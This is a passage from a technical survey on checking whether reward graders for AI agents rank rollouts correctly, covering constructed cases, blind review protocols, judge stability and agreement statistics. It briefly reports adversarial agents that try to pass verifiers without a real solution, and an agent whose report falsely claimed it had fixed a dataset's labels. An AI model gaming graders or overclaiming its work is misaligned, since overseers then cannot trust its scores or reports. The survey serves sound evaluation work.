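To find other paths, Reflection uses agents to construct harder cases. For its software tasks, one agent looks for requirements in the tests that the task description doesn't justify. Where practical, it demonstrates the problem by writing an alternative implementation that the verifier rejects. Another agent lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to write incomplete or incorrect solutions that pass. On terminal tasks, an adversarial agent with a list of known tricks tries to get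 full marks without a proper solution. Reflection removes every task where this agent succeeds.

Developers can also edit a finished result directly. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites work by Sun, who altered valid final states from several agent benchmarks and reran the official graders on them. Developers can make many near misses this way without any model calls.

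Constructed labels can be wrong, so an apparent grader error on a constructed case may be a mistake in how the case was constructed. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a check on 200 cases, one intended as valid and one as invalid for each task. Two people judged the cases blind and settled their disagreements. Their verdicts contradicted four of the intended labels (2%). Measured against the human verdicts, the verifier wrongly accepted two cases and wrongly rejected two.

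Edited rollouts may also be unlike anything an agent would do. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for building agent environments, raises this problem with its own tests of a verifier. The developers had changed the steps of a reference solution in ways that either kept it valid or broke it. They therefore added 450 rollouts from agents running on various models and labelled them by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, and its recall was 0.95, so it rejected about one in 20 successful rollouts.

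### What EngiWorld's validation leaves open

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) validates its graders on several kinds of constructed case. It has 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software. The graders reopen the files an agent delivers and check properties such as dimensions, loads and electrical connections. The task authors labelled the alternative and defective cases before running the graders, and a second annotator reviewed the labels independently of the graders' output.

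| Cases | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions, sampled at random | 96 | 96 |
| Alternative valid solutions | 85 | 85 |
| Empty deliveries | 21 | 0 |
| Reports that state results without the files | 21 | 0 |

The graders made no errors on these 223 cases. This shows that they can accept a second solution, and that an agent can't pass the tested tasks by delivering nothing or claiming results. It is much weaker evidence of how they will treat an unexpected solution.

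Of the 85 alternatives, 80 use the simulation programs Abaqus and ANSYS and come from tasks where the agent may choose its software. The benchmark's developers planned for this choice, so they had reason to write graders that allow it. The other five alternatives are lightweight designs made in FreeCAD. Most of the benchmark's tasks (931) test the use of one designated program, and none of the alternatives come from those tasks, except perhaps the FreeCAD designs. A single-path grader is most likely to fail on an alternative that nobody planned for.

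The published results contain no near misses either. An empty folder is much easier to reject than a finished part with one hole in the wrong place. The 96 reference solutions passed "after review and repair", so the result doesn't show how many failed at first.

The samples are also small. If a grader makes no errors on n randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is about 13% for 21 cases, 3.5% for 85 and 3% for 96. These limits assume random selection, so those calculated from the hand-picked alternatives and the defective deliveries are too low for the whole benchmark. None of the cases test whether a grader ranks the better of two valid designs first.

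An alternative method that is valid on one benchmark can break the rules on another. EngiWorld's graders try to detect agents that use scripts to complete graphical-interface tasks, while the reviewers of OSWorld-Verified counted a rollout that used shell commands as a success. The developer has to decide which methods a task allows before labelling any constructed cases.

### Which pairs to judge

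A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs. If a pass/fail grader passes two of the eight, 12 pairs have different scores, 15 are ties between failures and one is a tie between passes. Drawing pairs at random would give reviewers two failed rollouts more than half the time. It is better to divide the pairs by type and draw some from each.

Reviewers should first compare pairs with a large score gap. Within a group, the pair with the largest gap has the largest difference in advantage, so ranking it in the wrong order does the most damage to training. Reviewers will also often find these pairs the easiest to judge.

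Small score gaps occur only with graders that give partial scores, but they can affect training as much as large ones. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so 0.81 and 0.80 in a group of two have the same effect as 1 and 0. If reviewers can't tell which of two such rollouts is better, the model is probably being trained on noise in the grader's scores.

Rollouts that tie with failing scores may include a valid alternative that the grader wrongly rejected, as happened with the cabin upgrade, and rollouts that tie with passing scores may include a shortcut that the grader scored as highly as real work.

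Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to compare top scorers with one another. They study training that balances a higher score against staying close to the starting model. At the optimum, the trained model gives an answer y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the grader's score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, about 40% of the trained model's answers come from the tenth that the grader scored highest, and 0.4% from the tenth it scored lowest. Getting the order wrong among the worst answers therefore costs very little, while the same mistake among the best ones affects a large share of what the model goes on to produce.

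Their experiments support this. They had a language model compare pairs of answers and write new rubric criteria based on the differences. On one set of general prompts, training with a rubric refined on two good answers gave a 33.5% win rate against a reference model. The win rate rose to 36.8% with two great answers from a stronger model, and to 39.7% with four diverse pairs of great answers. The evidence for agents is indirect, because the experiments used written answers, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins. A pass/fail grader gives all the top rollouts the same score, so the equivalent step is to compare passing rollouts with one another.

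Within each type, some pairs are more likely than others to expose an error. You can find some of them by running a second grader and looking for disagreements. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a computer. On OSWorld tasks, the verifier passed 28 episodes that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends comparing a stricter and a more permissive version of the same grader and inspecting the cases where they differ. Reflection also looks within groups for nearly identical patches with different grades. At least one of those grades may well be wrong, unless the small difference between the patches matters.

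### Why a random sample is still necessary

Searching for suspicious pairs finds errors faster, but it makes the grader look worse than it is. Suppose a set of groups contains 1,000 pairs with a score gap, and a second grader ranks 100 of them in the opposite order. Reviewers judge a random 50 of the 100 suspicious pairs and a random 50 of the other 900.

| Pairs | Total | Judged | Inversions found | Pairs each judged one stands for | Estimated inversions |
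|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Other | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 21 | | 58 |

The reviewers found inversions in 21% of the pairs they judged, but the estimate for all 1,000 pairs is 5.8%. In general, if type h makes up N_h of N pairs, and reviewers judge n_h of them and find e_h inversions,

estimated rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (e_h / n_h)

The one inversion found among the other pairs accounts for almost a third of the estimate. A second would have raised the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, while an extra inversion among the suspicious pairs would have added only 0.2. If the reviewers had judged only suspicious pairs, they could not have known whether the other 900 contained 18 inversions or 180.

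The formula works only if the developer draws pairs at random within each type and knows how many pairs each type contains. It can't include constructed cases, because they don't come from a training batch. It also can't include rollouts from stronger models, because nobody knows how often the model in training will produce similar ones. The developer should report results on both kinds separately from the rate.

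*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows in simulations that estimates of an agent's quality and cost can be far off when the labels come from other rollouts. With 600 labels from a calibration set, the average error for the target agents was 0.188, partly because the well-labelled kinds of rollout made up only about a fifth of what those agents produced. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the target agents' own episodes reduced it to about 0.02. The paper doesn't give the total number of episodes, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels.

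A purely random sample is simple and unbiased, but at modest sizes it gives a wide confidence interval. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of training data for agents that use graphical interfaces, annotators judged 100 randomly chosen rollouts and agreed with the verifier on 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for the agreement rate. For pairs, the number of separate tasks also matters, because pairs from one group share rollouts and often the same fault.

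### An audit of two web-agent graders

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026) used both constructed cases and a reweighted sample, and the two gave very different results for the same graders. Its benchmark, MiniWeb, has 369 tasks on 65 synthetic websites. Each task is graded by programs that check the websites' request logs and by a language-model judge that is also given screenshots.

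The constructed cases came from recordings of people doing the tasks. The researchers cut each recording just before its last required step to make a near miss, and added an empty episode. Both graders rejected every empty episode, and each accepted 6 of the 182 near misses. Overall, the programs were right on 98.9% of cases and the judge on 98.2%.

These figures give almost no evidence about whether the programs reject valid work. The researchers had left out 119 recordings that the programs failed, some because the recorder had missed a form submission or the task had changed since. Leaving these out guaranteed that the remaining 183 valid recordings would all pass.

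For the audit, people judged 120 of 3,759 agent episodes without seeing the graders' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many episodes on which the graders disagreed. People judged single episodes, but the reweighting is the same for pairs.

| Graders' verdicts | All episodes | Audited | Judge right | Programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
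| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| Only the programs pass | 81 | 24 | 7 | 19 |

The last row contains an error. Exactly one grader must be right about each of those 24 episodes, so the counts should add up to 24, but they add up to 26. The group is so small that correcting either count changes the overall results by only about 0.2 points.

The programs were right on 65% of the audited episodes and the judge on 82%. After weighting each group by its share of all episodes, Pham-Dinh and colleagues get 88.9% for the programs and 92.2% for the judge. Two human labellers agreed with each other on 93.2% of the episodes where neither was unsure.

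Most of the programs' estimated errors were in episodes where the graders agreed. People reviewed 30 episodes that both graders had failed and judged 3 to be successes. At that rate, about 226 of the 2,256 such episodes would have been wrongly failed, out of roughly 420 estimated errors in total. Checking only the disagreements would have missed these 226.

The same counts give a rough false-negative rate of 24%, since about 1,700 episodes were successful by human judgement and the programs failed about 400 of them. The researchers could not have found this from the recordings. The figure is uncertain because 3 errors in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 27%. That range alone would put the false-negative rate between about 15% and 37%. The audit also used an earlier version of the tasks. It led the researchers to fix eight tasks that had a wrong check or required an unnecessary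 step, and they corrected more in a final review.

A different split of the 120 labels would have given a more precise overall rate. A textbook rule divides labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Judging by the audit's results for the programs, this rule would have put about nine in ten labels on episodes that both graders marked as failures, apart from a minimum for those that both passed. The researchers' split was better for finding faults and for learning which grader to believe when they disagree. A developer with enough reviewers can start with a small sample of every type, then put most of the remaining labels where the first results leave the most uncertainty.

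## Deciding independently which rollout is better

After the developer draws the pairs, a reviewer must decide which rollout in each pair is better. A reviewer who uses the grader's criteria for the task will repeat its mistakes. In the airline example, a reviewer who knows that the benchmark treats refusal as the correct outcome will probably mark down the cabin upgrade, as the verifier did, and the test will then show no inversion.

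### What the reviewer should not know

Reviewers should decide before they see the grader's score or any other automatic verdict. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 software tasks by senior engineers, compared three language-model graders with human engineers. When all three graders agreed, the engineers saw the verdict before they confirmed or overturned it. Some may have confirmed verdicts they would not have reached alone, so the agreement rates are probably a little too high. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, five engineers judged each task before they saw the automated analysis.

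Hiding which model produced a rollout also helps. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that guide agents' choices, three psychologists scored 100 rollouts without knowing the model or the automatic judge's scores.

A reviewer who starts from the reference solution is likely to look for differences from it and count them as faults. Reviewers still need facts about the task, which a developer can supply separately. Heiner and colleagues keep their real grading criteria secret but publish an invented example about a service that receives automatic messages from partner companies. The user wants the service to acknowledge even the messages it failed to process. The criterion accepts either a design that keeps those messages from being lost or a clear warning to the user, and it comes with the note "Judge the outcome, not the route." A human reviewer could work from the same note.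 If only the reference contains the right number, the reviewer can record a verdict before opening the reference, then record any change of mind.

Reviewers should judge each rollout by what the task was for. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a user of a charitable-giving app wanted people to be able to split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and 267 tests passed. But the app could already split donations, so it now had two code paths for one feature. A reviewer considering what the user needed would prefer a rollout that wrote no code and pointed to the existing feature, even though a reviewer checking whether the code works would prefer Claude's.

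### A review protocol

The procedure below combines practices from several of the studies in this section.

1. Before anyone opens a rollout, write down who wants the task done, what for, and which constraints are real.
2. Give the reviewer the task and two rollouts, labelled X and Y in random order, without scores, model names or the reference solution.
3. Show the result first: the files, the database or the running program. Then show the full transcript, with the agent's closing message last.
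4. Ask: "Which of these would the person who set the task rather have, considering how the agent got there?"
5. Accept four answers (X, Y, equal, cannot tell) and ask for a one-sentence reason.
6. Have at least two people judge each pair separately, and reverse the order for the second.
7. Let reviewers who disagree discuss the pair. If they still disagree, bring in a third. Keep everyone's first answer.

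Reviewers need both the transcript and the final state, because an agent may describe work it never did, and the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) addresses the second problem for computer-use agents by having people label individual steps.

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) gave six experts the screenshots, actions and reasoning from 1,302 web-agent rollouts. The experts could also open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. They recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating actions without making progress. They judged each rollout on its own, but the same questions can help a reviewer explain why they prefer one rollout to another.

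"Equal" means that the reviewer has seen enough to judge and would accept either rollout. "Cannot tell" means that the reviewer lacks evidence or expertise, so the pair should go to someone better placed to judge. Neither answer counts as agreement with the grader's preference. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) of 0.84 to 0.92 between people and its model judge. But it counts ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which inflates the figure.

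The more pairs reviewers leave undecided, the more the grader's agreement rate depends on how those pairs are counted. Suppose reviewers can't decide 20 of 100 pairs, and the grader matches them on 72 of the other 80. Its agreement rate is 90% if the undecided pairs are excluded, 92% if they count as agreement, and 72% if they count as errors. The developer should report the 90% together with the number of undecided pairs.

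### Where verdicts can come from

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that verdicts become less credible as they require fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often. This seems largely true of language-model agents too.

| Source of verdicts | Main cost | Typical error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Skilled time on every pair | Missed details in long transcripts, personal taste | Setting the reference verdicts |
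| Language-model judge | Several calls per pair, plus expert labels to check it | Bias, instability, mistakes shared with the grader | Extending expert verdicts to more pairs |
| Second grader built differently | Development time, then little per rollout | Gaps in its own criteria | Finding suspicious pairs |
| Later outcomes | Many further agent runs, or a long wait | Luck, faults in the measure of success | Comparing single steps or unfinished rollouts |

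A second grader is most useful when it tends to make the opposite kind of mistake from the first. Lù and colleagues found this pattern in the rule-based checks that web benchmarks use and a judge built on GPT-4o. Experts confirmed 83.8% of the rollouts that the rules passed, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the successful ones. The judge passed 83.1% of the successful rollouts, but experts confirmed only 69.8% of those it passed. So the rules mostly erred by rejecting successful rollouts, while the judge more often accepted unsuccessful ones. When the two disagree, an expert still has to decide which is right.

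When GPT-4o mini, a smaller judge, flagged a rollout for side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. These judge models are old now, but it's worth checking newer ones for the same weakness.

### Later outcomes and QVal

Some outcomes become known without extra testing, such as whether maintainers keep a fix or a customer calls again to complain. They take weeks to appear, and factors other than the rollout can influence them. For an unfinished rollout, a developer can get an outcome sooner by letting a strong agent take over and seeing how well it does.

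Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *QVal*, use this idea to test methods that score an agent's individual steps. They start from the Q-value, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

Q(s, a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following an expert policy

A policy is whatever chooses the actions, here a script, a planner or a strong model. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so success after n more steps gives a return of γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, the return is 0.77 for success after five steps and 0.36 after 20. A scoring method does well if it ranks actions in the same order as their Q-values. The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

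For terminal tasks, the researchers made the labels as follows.

1. DeepSeek v3.2 attempted 19 tasks. The researchers kept 118 successful rollouts and drew a state from the middle part of each, which left 100 states after filtering.
2. They collected up to four candidate actions for each state.
3. They restored the terminal to that state, forced the candidate action and let GPT-5.5 continue. They did this 16 times.
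4. The best return of the 16 became the action's label.

In three simpler environments (web applications, a household simulator and a grid game), the expert was a script or a planner. The researchers tested 21 scoring methods with six open-weight models of 9 to 122 billion parameters. Simple prompts that asked a model to score or rank actions did best on average, and more elaborate variants didn't reliably improve on them. Scoring programs written by a model produced an almost perfect ordering in the grid game but had negative correlations on terminal tasks.

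The results are less encouraging for choices within one state, which are closest to what a ranking test needs. When models ranked the candidate actions at the same state, the average correlation was 0.53 to 0.91 in the grid game but only 0.03 to 0.17 on terminal tasks. Scoring terminal actions one at a time gave correlations of 0.25 to 0.45 when Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the labels. These correlations pool actions from different states and tasks, so they can partly reflect how well a method identifies promising situations.

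The labels were fairly reliable. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7 largely preserved the order of the methods. In the household simulator, the planner's labels correlated at 0.83 with labels from the best of 32 DeepSeek continuations.

Taking the best of 16 continuations gives an action that leads to success once the same label as one that leads to success every time, if their quickest successes are equally quick. A strong expert may also recover from a bad step that would cause the model being trained to fail. Labeling also takes a lot of compute, since four actions at each of 100 states would need 6,400 continuations.

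For a ranking test, the more serious limit is that each terminal task's own verifier determines the return. If the airline verifier supplied the reward, every continuation that ended in a cabin upgrade would earn zero, and the Q-values would contain the same error. QVal can therefore test a step-by-step grader against a final check the developer trusts, but it can't test the check itself.

### How steady model judges are

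Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, showed two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of chat answers and asked which was better, 50 times per pair. The study measures instability by the flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict / all votes)

The average was 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in some pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge exceeded 20% on eight pairs. One pair reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

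| Votes per pair | How often the majority matches the 50-vote majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |

The 15 less stable pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. Setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 pairs.

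Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so some of the flipping probably happened because the answers were about equally good. The judges often picked a winner anyway, although their separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten on average. Both models are small and dated, and the study used chat answers, not agent rollouts. Its percentages may not apply to other graders or to rollouts, but a developer can repeat the measurement cheaply. A sensible routine is to take three to five votes per pair, add more where they split, and send pairs that stay split to a person.

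Repeated votes remove only random error. If a judge has a 60% chance of choosing the worse rollout in a given pair, a majority of 11 independent votes chooses it 75% of the time.

### Order, length and family

The same study reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, with answer A winning 21 of 29 pairs. This result may not show order bias, however. The study randomised the order, and GPT-4o-mini wrote answer A in each pair. The paper doesn't make clear whether a win for A means a win for the first position or for that particular answer, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, a possibility Yagubyan raises. A ranking test can guard against order bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and recording "cannot tell" if the verdict changes with the order.

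Recent evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, scored every rollout with judges from three families and found no sign that its Claude judge favoured Claude agents. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than an OpenAI judge did on rollouts from an OpenAI model, though the comparison covered only 32 rollouts. Most pairs in a ranking test will contain two rollouts from the model about to be trained, and this bias matters less there than in pairs that compare that model with a stronger one.

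Yagubyan and Heiner et al. both cite earlier findings that judges favour longer answers, but neither tests this. In agent rollouts, a judge with this bias would probably favour longer closing reports. A developer can check for this using pairs that experts have already judged. If the experts prefer the rollout with the longer report half the time and the judge prefers it 65% of the time, the judge is probably responding to length or to something correlated with it.

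### Mistakes the judge shares with the grader

A judge that reads the same faulty rubric as the grader can be stable, indifferent to order and wrong. Let e₁ be the share of pairs that the grader gets wrong, e₂ the share that the judge gets wrong, and b the share that both get wrong. If every pair has a better rollout and both always choose one, then

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b

Suppose each is wrong on 10% of pairs.

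| Overlap between their mistakes | Both wrong | Agreement | Apparent error rate of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 82% | 18% |
| Half shared | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| All shared | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The grader's true error rate is the same in every row. When the grader and the judge share all their mistakes, the developer sees none of them. When their mistakes are independent, the grader's measured error rate is almost twice its true rate. The middle row gives the right rate only by coincidence, since half of the apparent errors are the judge's.

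A judge from a different model family that sees neither the grader's rubric nor the reference solution should share fewer errors with the grader. Shared errors can be measured only with verdicts from outside both systems, so experts need to review some pairs on which the judge and the grader agree. That is where Pham-Dinh and colleagues found most of the estimated errors in their web-agent programs.

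### How often model judges agree with experts

Two more studies compared model judges with people on agent rollouts. *ClawTrack* (2026) scored individual turns of autonomous agents, and *iPrefBench* (2026) checked phone agents against lists of criteria.

| Study | What people and judges assessed | People with one another | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiner and colleagues | 293 verdicts on single criteria | 85% | 85% to 86% |
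| Heiner and colleagues | Which of two attempts is better, 15 pairs | 14 of 15 | 14, 13 and 9 of 15 |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | Success of 100 rollouts | kappa 0.78 | 86%, kappa 0.71 |
| *ClawTrack* | 200 scores on 50 turns | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.85 |
| *iPrefBench* | Criteria on 100 rollouts | Not measured | 95.7%, kappa 0.89 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. *iPrefBench* assigned each rollout to only one annotator, so its high figure can't be compared with agreement between annotators. *ClawTrack* compared its judge with the average of the human scores, which is easier to match than one person's scores because averaging removes some noise. The small gap between 0.85 and 0.87 therefore probably makes the judge look better than it is. The *MM-ToolSandBox* judge had the same advantage because it was compared with a majority vote of three experts, but its kappa was still lower than the kappa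 between the experts.

Only Heiner and colleagues tested whether graders could pick the better of two attempts. The three graders performed about equally well on single criteria, but they differed in how often they matched the reference engineer on which attempt was better: Gemini 4 Argon did so on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. One explanation is that a single serious fault can decide a preference, while the criterion figure weights every criterion equally. With so few pairs, chance could also account for much of the gap, since the 95% interval for 9 of 15 runs from 32% to 84%. Still, high agreement on criteria doesn't prove that a grader can rank attempts.

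Judges also differ in whether they err on the strict or the lenient side. The *MM-ToolSandBox* judge was strict, passing only 2 of the 56 rollouts that experts failed, while the reported pass rates imply that it failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. In *iOSWorld*, disagreements over criteria split almost evenly, with the judge too lenient in 79 and too strict in 69. The *Agent-ValueBench* judge most often erred by giving full credit for a criterion that people thought was only partly met. In 80 of 85 cases (94%), it agreed with the psychologists on which of two competing values an agent had put first, but that count excludes cases the psychologists found nearly tied.

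### When experts disagree

When Lù and colleagues had two experts label the same web-agent rollout, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), people and models graded an agent's goals, plans and actions, and agreement among the human annotators was only about 0.67 to 0.70.

When reviewers disagree, what to do next depends on their reasons. If one of them missed something in the transcript, such as a deleted file, discussion will resolve the disagreement. If they interpreted the task differently, the task needs rewording, and the pair of rollouts should be left out of the main result until then.

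Sometimes two reviewers both understand the rollouts fully but disagree because they want different things. One task that Heiner and colleagues describe asks an agent to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but its report opened by claiming it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Sonnet repaired one bug, added checks that exposed the remaining problems and said what it couldn't fix. The benchmark failed Opus for the overclaim, but an engineer who planned to review the code anyway might reasonably prefer Opus's attempt. Whoever owns the task has to decide how much the report's accuracy should count. If they haven't decided, the developer should mark the pair as disputed and not count either order as an inversion.

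Even when every pair has a right answer, reviewers' mistakes limit how well a grader can appear to do. Suppose two reviewers each find the right answer with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is p = a² + (1 − a)². If they do better than chance, this gives

a = (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2

If a reviewer is right with probability a, a perfect grader would match that reviewer with probability a, and a grader that is right with probability g would match with probability ga + (1 − g)(1 − a). The table applies this formula to agreement rates like those above, treating each as a rate for pairs.

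| Two reviewers agree on | A perfect grader matches one reviewer on | A grader that is right on 95% of pairs | A grader that is right on 85% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.3% | 94% | 90% | 81% |
| 85% | 92% | 88% | 79% |
| 70% | 82% | 78% | 72% |

Even a perfect grader would be expected to fail a requirement of 95% agreement with one reviewer in all three cases. Noisy verdicts also make good and bad graders harder to tell apart. The true difference between the last two graders is 10 percentage points, but at 70% reviewer agreement the measured difference is only about six.

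More reviewers help if their mistakes are independent. If three reviewers are each right 92% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. But if all three wrongly believe that the airline wants every such request refused, they will all reject the cabin upgrade. They can find this mistake by asking the airline, but not by adding a fourth reviewer who shares the belief.

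## Measuring how often the grader gets the order right

After reviewers give their verdicts, the developer counts the agreements, inversions and ties. Several statistics summarise these counts, and the same grader can look good on one and useless on another, so it helps to know what each leaves out.

### Six rollouts, six measures

Suppose reviewers rank six rollouts of one task from R1, the best, to R6, the worst, and the grader gives partial scores.

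| Rollout | Grader's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (best) | 0.4 | −0.26 |
| R2 | 1.0 | +1.32 |
| R3 | 1.0 | +1.32 |
| R4 | 0.4 | −0.26 |
| R5 | 0.2 | −0.79 |
| R6 (worst) | 0 | −1.32 |

The advantages are calculated from a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.379. The grader puts 11 of the 15 pairs in the right order. It reverses the order in two pairs (R1 and R2, R1 and R3) and gives equal scores in two (R1 and R4, R2 and R3).

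| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 11 / 13 | 84.6% |
| Tie rate | 2 / 15 | 13.3% |
| Tie-aware accuracy (a tie counts as half) | (11 + 1) / 15 | 80% |
| Kendall's tau-b | (11 − 2) / √(13 × 15) = 9 / √195 | 0.64 |
| Top-1 accuracy | R1 is not among the top scorers | 0% |
| Recovery | Depends on how much better R1 is | 40% if quality falls in equal steps |

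The grader is 80% or 85% accurate overall, but it does no better than chance on the five pairs that include R1, the best rollout. It gets two of those pairs right, inverts two and ties one. Of the other ten pairs, it gets nine right and ties one. R1 also gets a negative advantage, the same as R4's. If R1 solved the task in a way the grader doesn't accept, training on this group would make the model less likely to solve it that way again.

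### Accuracy and ties

Accuracy on untied pairs counts only pairs in which the grader gives the two rollouts different scores. A grader that rarely does so, such as a pass/fail grader, can therefore still do well on this measure.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, work out the effect for graders of generated images, and the formula carries over to any task with a list of requirements. Suppose there are K requirements, and q_k is the probability that a rollout meets exactly k of them. A grader that passes only rollouts meeting all K can order a pair only when one rollout meets them all and the other doesn't. Among pairs that differ in quality, the share it orders correctly is

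2q_K(1 − q_K) / (1 − Σ q_k²)

If there are four requirements and a rollout is equally likely to meet any number of them from zero to four, the grader correctly orders 0.32 / 0.80 = 40% of the pairs that differ in how many requirements they meet. It ties the other 60%, even though it never makes a mistake about whether a rollout meets all the requirements. Its accuracy is 100% on untied pairs, and its tie-aware accuracy is 70%. Liu and colleagues show that a score equal to the share of requirements met would order every pair correctly, but this result depends on their assumptions that the grader judges each requirement without error and that all requirements matter equally.

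Tie-aware accuracy includes ties but doesn't distinguish them from inversions. A grader that inverts 20% of pairs and ties none scores 80%, and so does one that ties 40% and inverts none. Training with the first grader would reinforce the worse rollout in a fifth of the pairs, while the second grader's ties would slow training. The developer should therefore report the shares of correct, inverted and tied pairs separately.

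Accuracy also depends on how the developer combines tasks. If the grader gets all 15 reviewed pairs right on one task and the only reviewed pair wrong on another, its accuracy is 94% over all pairs but 50% as an average over tasks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy for each prompt and then averages over prompts, which stops a few heavily sampled tasks from dominating. If the developer sampled some types of pair more often than others, this average must also include the weights for each type.

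### Kendall's tau-b

Tau-b subtracts inversions from correct pairs and scales the result to run from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for the same order:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_g)(C + D + T_r))

C is the number of correct pairs and D is the number of inversions. T_g is the number of pairs that only the grader ties, and T_r is the number that only the reviewers tie. The statistic is widely used in other fields, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) is based on it.

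*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of automatic metrics for machine translation, describes two weaknesses of tau-b that also apply here. The first is that tau-b gives no credit for a correct tie. In the paper's example, people rate six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets every tie right and reverses one pair. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to the translations in six pairs that people rated equal. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. The paper proposes counting a pair as correct if the metric orders it correctly or correctly ties it, which gives 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second.

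If reviewers judge two rollouts equal but the grader scores them differently, that is a real fault for agent training. GRPO turns any score difference within a group into a training signal, so the model learns from something the reviewers didn't care about. The developer can separately report the share of "equal" pairs that the grader scores differently.

The second and worse weakness is that tau-b becomes zero divided by zero when every rollout in a group gets the same score, and in practice people drop the group from the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a metric's finely graded scores into a few wide bands, and its average tau-b rose substantially because the hardest groups now had constant scores and no longer counted. A pass/fail grader has the same effect without anyone intending it. With a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, only about a third of the groups would contain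 both passes and failures, and the average tau-b would cover only those. Anyone who reports an average tau-b should also report how many groups it leaves out. Tie-aware accuracy doesn't have this problem, since a group of wrongly tied rollouts counts as 50%.

### Top-1 accuracy and recovery

Top-1 accuracy is the share of groups in which the grader gives its highest score to the best rollout. If the best rollout ties with others for the highest score, the group counts as a fraction, such as one third for a three-way tie. In groups of six, random choice is right one time in six, and the developer should report that baseline next to the result.

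It also takes fewer verdicts to measure. Comparing every pair of the six rollouts takes 15 verdicts, but finding the best takes only five, provided the verdicts are consistent with one another. The drawback is that all wrong picks count equally, even though picking R2 does little harm if R2 is almost as good as R1.

Recovery corrects for this by asking how much quality the choice gained:

recovery = (quality of the grader's choice − average quality) / (best quality − average quality)

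The averages cover all groups. Zero means the grader chooses no better than chance, and 100% means it always finds the best rollout. In the example, the grader chooses between R2 and R3 at random, and the result depends on numbers that can't be worked out from the order alone.

| True quality of R1 to R6 | Random choice | Grader's choice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.925 | 82% |
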